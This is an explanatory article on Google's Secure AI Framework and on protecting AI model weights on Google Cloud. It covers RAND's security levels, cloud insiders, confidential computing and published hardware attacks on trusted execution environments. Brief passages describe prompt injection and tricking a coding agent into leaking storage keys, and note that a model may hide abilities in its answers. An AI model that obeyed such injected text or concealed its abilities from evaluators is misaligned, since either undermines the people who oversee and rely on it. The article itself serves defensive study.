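# Google's Secure AI Framework and the protection of model weights on Google Cloud

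## Why weights on a rented computer are hard to protect

In June 2023, Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of guidelines for securing artificial intelligence systems. Google Cloud, which rents out the company's computers, sells tools for applying the guidelines. One is confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from a machine's owner while the machine processes it. Several of Google's AI competitors run their models on Google's hardware, so the security of those models depends partly on a rival.

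### What a thief would take

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model predicts text well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Model weights are worth far more to a thief than most files, because stealing them avoids the expense of training a model and the work of collecting data and refining the training method. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND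 thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

A developer that serves its model over the internet can ban a user, filter requests or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and the thief can make more copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It based this count on press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The developer may also never learn of a theft because, as SecurityWeek pointed out, a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering the original.

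The size of a large model's weights helps the defender somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Sending that much data takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. RAND expected the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The know-how behind a model is much harder to contain. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a person can pass on some of it in a brief conversation, whereas weights form a single digital object that a company can lock up.

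A lab can't make money from weights it keeps locked up, because it has to load them into the memory of working machines to answer customers. A popular model needs many copies running at once. Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), has 216 gigabytes of memory in its current 8t version, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. One copy of a one-terabyte model would need at least five of these chips.

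### How a cloud provider divides a computer

A cloud service runs on physical hosts, which are servers with processors, memory and often AI chips. The provider installs a hypervisor on each host, software that divides it among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The customer who rents it controls what happens inside it, while the provider controls the hypervisor and the host.

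The hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart by maintaining tables that map each one's memory addresses to locations in physical memory. A program in one virtual machine cannot read another's memory because it has no address for it. This isolation protects customers from one another and the provider from its customers. It does not protect customers from the provider, because on an ordinary host the provider's hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory.

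The provider's staff can also access the machines that run the hypervisor. Administrators install and update the provider's software and can often reach a host remotely. Technicians enter the building to replace failed parts, and can attach a device to a machine or take a component away. A careful provider limits who may do these things and keeps a log. A large AI customer may also rent whole machines, which removes other customers from the host. Either way, the provider still has access, so the customer relies on the provider's rules and the people who enforce them.

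Encryption seems the obvious answer, and for most of a file's life it is. Security engineers distinguish three states of data:

- Data at rest sits in storage. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key.
- Data in transit crosses a network. Encryption defeats someone who taps the cable.
- Data in use is in memory, where a processor is working on it.

Ordinary encryption covers only the first two. A machine normally has to decrypt data before an AI model can process it (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). Running a model means multiplying its weights by numbers computed from the user's request, and a chip needs the unencrypted values to do that. Cryptographers have devised ways to calculate on encrypted numbers, but these remain far too slow for a large model.

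The weights might be encrypted in storage and while crossing the data centre, but they become plain numbers when the customer's virtual machine decrypts them and loads them into the memory of the host and its AI chips. Keeping the encryption key away from the provider helps less than one might expect, because the virtual machine must hold the key in memory to decrypt the weights, and the hypervisor can read that memory too. If a lab sells access to a model around the clock, the weights are exposed in memory the whole time.

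### Who might take them

RAND listed 38 methods of attack that could help someone steal weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Several start outside the company, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, in which a targeted phishing campaign compromised trade secrets of leading American companies, including Google.

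An attacker who is another customer of the same cloud starts instead from a virtual machine that may share a host with the victim's. From there, the attacker needs either a flaw in the hypervisor or a side channel, which leaks information through something like timing or power use. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how practical side channels are.

RAND's experts disagreed much less about insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, and generally considered them a significant source of risk. A lab's own researcher may already have permission to work with the weights, and may sell them, give in to blackmail or have taken the job to steal them.

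Renting a computer adds the provider's staff to the people who might gain access to the weights. A cloud administrator doesn't need a password to the lab's systems, because the administrator's access comes from beneath the virtual machine. An executive of the provider has even more power and could instruct staff to look. The lab did not hire these people, cannot vet them and would struggle to see what they do. People disagree about whether they count as insiders, and the answer affects what a lab's security promises cover.

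A state can use any of these routes. It can recruit an administrator or tamper with equipment before delivery, and it may know of software flaws that no one else has found. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret. It warned that companies would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations.

### RAND's five security levels

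Security that stops a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence agency, so a claim that weights are "secure" means little until someone names the attacker. RAND's 2024 study proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
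| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
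| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

The scale is cumulative, so a system at SL4 should also stop everyone named in the rows above it. No level guarantees protection, since a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. RAND attached a list of suggested measures to each level but said the lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

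For a rented computer, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, the first level defined to guard against insiders. RAND described insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Its example of an insider at SL3 is a company employee, so it is unclear where a cloud technician fits on the scale.

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the weights a priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first revision of a standard for data centres that would meet that level.

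RAND noted that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers, and a small company would find it hard to guard a building as well as Google does. Moving to a cloud gives such a company better protection against burglars and ordinary hackers, but it then has to trust the operator.

### Who depends on Google's hardware

Google first designed TPUs for its own services, such as voice recognition and translation. Amin Vahdat, the Google executive in charge of AI infrastructure, writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) that Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), trading firms, retailers and universities. The count doesn't show how many of them keep valuable weights on the chips.

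Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the largest publicly known dependence on Google Cloud. In April 2026, it announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, most of it in the United States (Anthropic, 2026). It expected the first of that capacity to start operating in 2027. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on TPUs, as well as on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and Google Cloud sells access to Claude through its Vertex AI service. In the same announcement, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider.

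Anthropic has now committed more money to Google than to Amazon or Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the figures from Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing. Google is due at least $121.3 billion, compared with $110 billion for Amazon and about $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, so leaving Google's machines quickly would be expensive.

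Google is also one of Anthropic's funders and can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease AI chips, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so some of its computing may eventually move to buildings it controls.

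OpenAI's relationship with Google is newer and has two separate parts. In October 2026, Google Cloud began offering OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to selected business customers in a private preview. Google Cloud processes the requests, according to *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the models run on Google's machines, their weights must be in those machines' memory. Google planned to add confidential computing to the service but had not done so when the preview opened.

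The other part is a plan to buy TPUs, for which the evidence is weaker. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relies on one unnamed person and gives no financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also cites an unnamed source, who said the final terms were not yet known; both companies declined to comment. According to LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), OpenAI partly confirmed a few days later that it would install TPUs in the data centres that serve its models.

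When a TPU is outside Google's data centres, a lab has to trust different people with its weights. Google already lets some customers put TPUs in their own data centres. According to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud in 2027, which would make it the first rival cloud to do so. If a lab rented a TPU from Oracle, Oracle's technicians would be near its weights instead of Google's, though the lab would still depend on Google's chip design. A lab that ran TPUs in its own building would mainly face threats from its own insiders.

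Where Google does run the machines, it also competes with the labs that rent them. It trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, the same family of chips that it rents to other labs, and it sells Gemini to many of the businesses that might otherwise buy Claude or OpenAI's models. Google's engineers could learn a good deal about how a rival builds its models by examining the rival's weights. Google also has strong reasons not to take them, because a proven theft would endanger Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment, damage a company that Google funds and frighten its other cloud customers. Those reasons are much less likely to deter an employee whom a foreign intelligence service is paying or blackmailing than to deter Google as a company.

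## What the Secure AI Framework asks for

Two Google security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, announced SAIF in a blog post on 8 June 2023. The post listed theft of the model first among the risks specific to AI, ahead of poisoned training data and malicious prompts. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023), published the same day, described SAIF as a set of best practices against hacking.

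Google's *Why SAIF?* describes SAIF as "an externalization" of the framework the company uses internally. Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025), all Google employees, wrote in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* that SAIF still guides the company as it updates its own security controls.

### The six elements

The original framework has six elements. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide for practitioners, presents them as levers to use together, in no particular order.

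1. **Extend existing security to AI.** Web developers already filter what users type so that nobody can slip commands to a database. A company can adapt that filtering to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.
2. **Watch AI systems for attacks.** A security team can monitor what goes into and comes out of a model, and look for anything unusual.
3. **Automate defences.** An analyst may need a long time to work out what a piece of malware does. An AI model can review the code quickly and help write a rule for detecting it.
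4. **Use the same controls everywhere.** Google extends its default protections to AI platforms such as Vertex AI, so that teams don't each invent their own.
5. **Keep testing and adjusting.** A company can have a red team, a group of friendly hackers, attack its AI products and then use the findings to improve its defences.
6. **Judge risks in their business context.** An AI system that helps make decisions about healthcare needs heavier protection than one used for marketing.

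The framework's recommendations are broad enough to apply to a bank with a chatbot, and they offer little specific help with protecting model weights. The practitioner guide comes closest, saying that companies may need encryption to keep people from stealing or tampering with their models.

### The Risk Map

Google later added the SAIF Risk Map, which is much more specific. It divides an AI system into four components, which Google describes in *SAIF risk map components*. The data component covers everything from the original sources to the finished training set. The infrastructure component includes the code, the training process, storage and the serving systems that run a model for its users. The model component consists of the model and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The application component consists of products built on the model, including agents, which are AI systems that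 use other software on a user's behalf.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* places 15 risks on these components. For each risk, it shows where the problem enters, where someone might notice it and where a company can reduce it. Data poisoning, for example, can enter while a company collects its training data.

Google's *Controls* lists 24 controls to address the risks. Sixteen address particular risks, and the other eight, such as red teaming and incident planning, apply to all of them. Google assigns each control to model creators (who train or develop models), model consumers (who build products with them) or both. A lab that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it is both a creator and a consumer.

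Neither role fits a company that only owns the computers, as Google does when it rents TPUs to Anthropic. The practitioner guide has the same gap, since it divides responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use AI systems. SAIF therefore covers what a lab should do itself, but not what it should demand from its cloud provider.

### Model exfiltration

Google calls the theft of a model "model exfiltration." *Risks* defines it as "unauthorized appropriation of an AI model" to replicate what the model does or extract intellectual property. The thief might hack into a cloud environment, misuse an insider's access or take over a privileged insider's account. Google also includes models stored on phones and other devices, where the attacker may be holding the hardware.

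Google says a model's file size is "fairly modest" and no major obstacle to theft, but RAND expected the size of frontier models to help defenders. The two views are partly compatible, because Google is describing AI models in general and most are far smaller than a frontier lab's best. Size helps defenders mainly when they monitor or limit outbound traffic, and none of the controls Google lists for exfiltration specifically requires either.

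Google's real-world example is the leak of Meta's Llama model, which appeared online without the licence review that Meta required. The example doesn't closely match the cloud break-in that Google describes, because Meta was already giving the weights to people who passed its review. The leak mostly shows how little control a developer has after it hands out copies.

Google prescribes three controls for exfiltration:

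- **Inventory management** means keeping track of every model, dataset and piece of code. A lab has more weights files than one might think, because training saves a series of checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the final version.
- **Access control** means minimising internal access to weights "in storage and in production use". The second half of that phrase matters most on a rented computer, where the host's operator can reach the memory of a running model.
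- **Secure-by-default tooling** means choosing software and hardware that are safe without special configuration.

Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, adds a fourth control, integrity management. This makes tampering detectable, but it would do little against a thief who copies a file without changing the original. Google's main list of controls doesn't connect integrity management to exfiltration.

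### One weights file on Google Cloud

SAIF's controls don't depend on any particular product. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a 2025 technical paper by Curry and Beanish, matches each control to Google's services. It follows the principle of shared responsibility, under which a cloud provider secures the underlying system and the customer secures what it builds there. For every control, the paper separates what Google does automatically from what the customer should consider adding.

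When a company trains a model on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, and saves the weights in Google's cloud storage, Google protects them without the customer having to do anything. It encrypts the weights in storage, using strong standards such as AES-256, and whenever they travel between its data centres over its private network. The data centres have physical security, and their servers have a minimal operating system and security chips such as Titan, which help verify that a machine's software is genuine when it starts.

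Google also logs administrative actions by default. However, Curry and Beanish note in a footnote that Data Access logs, which can show who read a file, are optional. A customer that never turned them on may have no record that anyone copied the weights.

Under access control, the only default protection that Curry and Beanish list is encryption. The customer has to set up the rest:

| Tool | What it does for the weights | Whom it mainly restrains |
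|---|---|---|
| Identity and Access Management | Sets which people and programs may use the file | The customer's staff and intruders with stolen accounts |
| VPC Service Controls | Puts a perimeter around the customer's projects and blocks unauthorised transfers out of it | Malicious insiders and compromised virtual machines |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | Let the customer control and revoke the key to the stored file | Anyone who needs that key |
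| Access Transparency | Logs access to customer data by Google's staff | Google's staff, after the fact |
| Access Approval | Lets the customer approve such access beforehand | Google's staff |
| Confidential computing | Encrypts the model in memory while it runs | The hypervisor and cloud administrators |

Several of these protections work best together. Access rules alone won't stop an employee who has good reason to read the weights from copying them to a private account, but the perimeter should block the transfer. A customer can also set organisation-wide policies that require some protections, such as the use of its own encryption keys, so that one careless team cannot skip them.

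Customers can keep their encryption keys in Google's software, in dedicated hardware or outside Google Cloud. Revoking a key cuts off access to the stored file, but not to copies that have already been decrypted, including the one in a running model's memory.

Access Transparency and Access Approval deal directly with Google's employees. Google promises to log every time its staff access customer data for support or operational reasons, and a customer that uses Access Approval can refuse that access. Because Google operates both systems, they are more useful against a curious or careless technician than against Google's management or an administrator skilled enough to avoid the log. Confidential computing is the only tool in the table that uses hardware to keep the operator out, and Curry and Beanish recommend it for "highly sensitive AI workloads".

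### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, which Google lists separately as model reverse engineering. The attacker sends a model thousands of questions, saves the answers and trains another model on the pairs. The resulting distilled model has different weights but reproduces some of the original's abilities at a lower cost than developing them from scratch. Google's example is Alpaca, which a Stanford team made by training Meta's small LLaMA 7B model on 52,000 examples of following instructions.

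In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, though they accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

The defences have almost nothing in common with those against exfiltration. Google prescribes application access management, which includes limiting how many requests an account can make. It assigns this control to model consumers, since they run the applications through which users query the model. Encrypting memory does not help, because the attacker is a user and the model is meant to answer its users. A lab could therefore completely prevent exfiltration of its weights and still lose part of their value to attackers who query its product.

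### Agents and the Coalition for Secure AI

SAIF has changed since 2023, mostly in response to AI agents. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0 in October 2025. Its three principles are that agents need well-defined human controllers, carefully limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Google's *Focus on Agents* applies these principles to two existing risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and adds a control that requires logs of what an agent does.

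The update barely mentions model theft, but it is relevant because Google warns that agents can reveal passwords and access keys people give them. If a lab's coding agent holds a key to the storage where the lab keeps its weights, an attacker who tricks the agent may not need to deceive an employee.

In September 2025, Google donated part of the framework's data to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The donation included a risk map that the coalition will maintain and expand, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft among the founders, so the group has included Google's rivals and some of its largest customers from the start. CoSAI now lists shared responsibility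 among its areas of work, which would be a natural place to settle a cloud provider's responsibilities to a lab whose weights it hosts.

### No attacker levels, pass marks or outside audit

SAIF's advice on weights is sensible, but a company can follow it strictly or very loosely. Google tells companies to minimise internal access, but doesn't suggest how many people might still have it or which attackers the remaining protections should stop. RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5 defines each level by the attackers it should stop. A company that had adopted all three of Google's controls against exfiltration still wouldn't know which level it had reached.

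SAIF's self-assessment has 13 questions, including one on whether a company has "robust access controls" to prevent unauthorised reading or copying of its models. The company decides what counts as robust. It then receives a report that sorts risks into those relevant to it and those it has "mitigated". Google doesn't collect the answers and describes the exercise as informational, a way to start conversations. Elsewhere on the site, it advises companies to audit their controls regularly but doesn't require an outside auditor. Customers have no certificate or score they can use to check a company's claim that it follows SAIF.

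Curry and Beanish wrote the implementation paper for businesses that use Vertex AI to run Google's models or to train and adjust their own. A frontier lab that rents thousands of chips and runs its own software on them can probably use many of the same tools, but the paper doesn't include a design for protecting weights across a cluster of that size. Such a lab may also negotiate terms that ordinary customers never see.

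Google could fairly reply that SAIF was never meant to do what these critics ask of it. Google intends it to guide any organisation that creates AI models, products or features, and to serve both executives who want an overview and engineers securing a particular system. A single pass mark for a hospital's chatbot and a frontier model would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Google also planned from the start to help develop formal standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, which companies can seek certification against.

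This is a good defence of SAIF as general guidance, but a weaker one if Google or a customer cites the framework as evidence that a frontier model is safe from a foreign intelligence agency. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide that evidence either, since it certifies how an organisation manages AI and doesn't test whether a particular attacker could steal its weights.

Independent assessments of SAIF are few and brief. Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* observed when SAIF launched that much of the advice was familiar from conventional software development. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many thefts of weights would begin with an ordinary stolen password. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) called SAIF a "concise, actionable playbook" and especially liked its treatment of agents, but placed it only in the "Assess" category of its guide to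 new technology. Neither assessment tested whether companies that follow SAIF are harder to steal from.

Researchers have examined Google's Frontier Safety Framework much more closely than SAIF. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SAIF does not appear to have had a comparable review.

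## How confidential computing shields weights while a model runs

Confidential computing protects data in use by running a customer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor and its memory. The processor holds an encryption key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, and uses it to decrypt data entering the chip and encrypt data returning to memory. The chip computes on unencrypted data, but an administrator who reads the host's memory finds only ciphertext.

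On Google Cloud, the TEE usually encloses a whole virtual machine, which Google calls a Confidential VM and has sold since 2020. The hypervisor still starts the machine and can switch it off, so a hostile operator could interrupt a lab's service but shouldn't be able to read its weights.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

A lab needs to know that the protection is on before it sends anything worth stealing, since a dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. The lab therefore withholds the key to its weights until the machine passes attestation, a check based on a report that the hardware signs. A run has six steps:

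1. The lab encrypts its weights, uploads the file to Google's storage and keeps the key on a server that Google doesn't control.
2. The Confidential VM starts. As its software loads, the machine computes a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The processor puts the measurements and its own firmware version in an attestation report, then signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
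4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software that the lab approved.
5. If they match, the lab's server releases the key in a form that only this TEE can open.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the TEE. It checks that the AI chip is also in its protected mode and sends the weights to it over an encrypted link.

The sixth step is necessary because a language model runs mostly on an accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), and not on the main processor. Nvidia's GPUs have a confidential mode with their own attestation. The H100 holds the weights unencrypted in its memory and blocks outside access to them.

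Every legitimate software update changes the fingerprints, so the lab has to approve the new ones before its machines can restart. Firmware updates can also cause problems. After one in October 2025, AMD's processors began producing reports in a new format, and Google Cloud warned customers in its release notes that their checking software might break.

### What AMD's and Intel's designs add

Google uses three processor technologies for Confidential VMs. The oldest, AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A hypervisor can't read the memory, but it may still be able to tamper with it, for example by replacing an encrypted page with an older version.

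SEV-SNP, AMD's later version, makes this kind of tampering much harder. The processor records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from changing that page. SEV-SNP also produces attestation reports signed by AMD's hardware, whereas Google's standard attestation for plain SEV relies on a virtual security chip that Google's software provides.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) offer roughly the same protection as SEV-SNP. The processor places the virtual machine in an isolated "trust domain", encrypts its memory and signs reports about it. A small piece of Intel software sits between the hypervisor and the domain. Young and Lugani explain in *From clicks to clusters* that TDX machines on Google Cloud also record measurements of their software in special registers, which a verifier can check.

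### Who checks the report

Google runs a verifier called Google Cloud Attestation. According to Google Cloud, it gathers evidence from the machine, compares it with approved values and Google's internal security policies, and issues signed claims that a key server can rely on. This is convenient, but a lab that relies on it is trusting Google to vouch for its own machine. A dishonest operator that controlled the verifier could approve an unprotected machine and receive the key.

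A customer can choose a verifier other than Google. In June 2026, Google made Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, generally available for Confidential Space, its locked-down environment for sharing sensitive data. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Intel can check the environment before a key server releases any keys. Google would then need Intel's cooperation, or a forged report, to pass off an unprotected machine as safe. The customer still has to trust Intel, which also makes the processor in a TDX machine. A customer with enough engineers can check the signed reports itself.

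Confidential Space also restricts the customer's own staff. Google designed it so that only the approved program, and not the person operating it, can access the data inside. This could let a lab's engineers keep a model running without being able to copy it.

### What customers can rent

Google's protected machines with AI chips are fairly new:

| Product | Protection | AI chips per machine | Status |
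|---|---|---|---|
| H100 machine | Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode | One, with 80 GB of memory | Preview April 2025, generally available 31 July 2025 |
| G4 machine | AMD SEV and Nvidia's confidential mode | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, with 96 GB | Preview 16 June 2026, generally available 7 August 2026 |
| Confidential Space with Hopper GPUs (the H100's family) | As for the H100 machine | One | General availability announced 23 June 2026 |
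| TPU 8tx | AMD SEV, extended to the TPU | Not published | Announced 9 November 2026, "Coming soon" |

A large model needs far more than one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It needs at least 13 H100s (1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5) or 11 of the G4's GPUs, and more in practice because the chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing. The customer can't join 13 protected machines together, because Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clusters of confidential GPU machines. At the same size per parameter, a protected H100 has room for somewhat fewer than 80 billion parameters, which is enough for many useful models.

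Other limits would be a problem for a lab that serves customers around the clock. Google offers the protected H100 machine in only three zones and doesn't let customers reserve it in advance. TDX machines can't run on hosts that Google dedicates to one customer, so a lab that uses TDX can't keep other customers off its host. The G4 is much easier to get, since Google sells the protected version in every region that has the standard one, but it uses plain SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's defences against tampering.

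A very large customer can get more than this list offers. Apple runs part of Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers, on Google Cloud. Lugani and Narjala say that it combines Intel TDX with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, a pairing that isn't among Google's standard configurations. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes custom work by both companies that goes well beyond ordinary confidential computing, and promises that outside researchers can verify its privacy commitments. A frontier lab could presumably negotiate something similar, but Apple's design mainly protects users' requests, and a lab would want its weights protected as carefully.

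### TPU 8tx

In November 2026, Google Cloud's confidential computing did not protect weights on TPUs, which Anthropic and other labs rent in large numbers. Google still told customers that they could not attach TPUs to Confidential VMs.

AMD and Google call TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). It uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, Google's training chip, but replaces Google's own Axion host processor with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC. TechRadar suggests that Google chose AMD because Google's established confidential computing products all run on AMD and Intel processors.

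In the new system, SEV extends the protected environment from the host to the TPUs. It checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving that TPU direct access to protected memory. AMD says that weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU runs. This description leaves open whether the TPU's own memory is encrypted.

Google had already protected TPUs for its own use. Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, sends demanding requests from people's phones to Gemini models running on TPUs inside secure enclaves. eWeek's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* cites an audit by the security firm NCC Group which suggested that the service effectively limits exposure of user data to outsiders, but notes that Google ultimately controls the infrastructure. Google owns both the weights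 and the machines in that service, whereas TPU 8tx could let a customer run its own weights on Google's machines without giving Google access to them.

It is unclear whether a frontier lab could use TPU 8tx for its best model. A one-terabyte model would need several of the chips, and Google hasn't published how many chips one protected environment can span. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reported that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates for the system. Google aims it at regulated businesses and governments, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as suited to confidential inference (running a finished model) and "small-scale training". A lab training a frontier model would more likely use TPU 8t, whose Axion hosts don't support Confidential VMs, so the unfinished weights would lack this protection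 throughout training.

### The cost in speed

Google promises "minimal performance impact" for the G4 and a near-zero penalty for TPU 8tx. In an independent study, *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models with and without protection. On an Nvidia H100, confidential mode reduced the text produced per second by 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once. At 8%, a lab would need about 109 chips to do the work of 100.

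The performance penalty is small because most of the extra work is encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU. The weights are sent to the GPU once, when the model loads, and stay in its memory. After that, only short pieces of text go back and forth. The penalty could be larger for a model split over many chips, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Measurements on one GPU don't capture that added penalty.

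Google warned that a February 2025 security fix for SEV-SNP machines might reduce performance, and that further updates could lengthen their startup times between August and November 2026. It also warns of lower network bandwidth and higher latency on Confidential VMs in general, but gives no figures.

### Testing a model without seeing its weights

In August 2026, Google DeepMind used Confidential Space to let outsiders test a proprietary model without showing them its weights or seeing their test questions. Normally, either the testers must send their questions to the developer, which might then train its model on them, or the developer must hand over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to put the questions and the weights inside the same protected environment.

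Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a double-blind evaluation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI companies, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own prompts. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the submission and approval of each side's code before it ran on protected GPUs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had run a trial of this approach in 2024, but they used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had confidential material to protect.

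The pilot is good evidence that the method is practical, but it didn't test the case of a lab that rents from Google. Google owned both the weights and the cloud, so the weights only had to stay hidden from testers who had no control over the machines. The testers were in a rival lab's position, because they put their prompts on a computer that Google operated.

When Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers can install on their own premises, the model's weights sit in buildings that Google doesn't control. Google relies partly on Nvidia's confidential computing to protect them. Its willingness to do this is a better sign of its confidence in the technology than any marketing claim, though contracts and customers' concern for their reputations also protect Google.

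The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to study private evaluation methods with OpenMined (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes extending such testing to a model's internal calculations, which might reveal abilities that the model hides in its answers. Enough of those calculations could help someone reconstruct the weights, so the proposal also limits what may leave the protected environment.

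### Attacks on the hardware

The cheapest known way to defeat a TEE requires physical access to the server. In *Battering RAM* (2025), researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory. It defeated AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs. The device worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, but Google's SEV-SNP machines use processors from the DDR4 generation.

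An attack called *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that newer servers, which use DDR5 memory, are vulnerable too. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix spent less than $1,000 on equipment to record traffic between the processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines, including keys used to sign attestation reports.

Stealing a signing key is worse than reading one machine's memory. An attacker with the key can forge a report from an unprotected computer, and if a verifier trusts the report, the lab will send its decryption key to that computer. The team also used the attack to undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. A lab can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific processors it knows are in a guarded building, but it then depends on physical security again.

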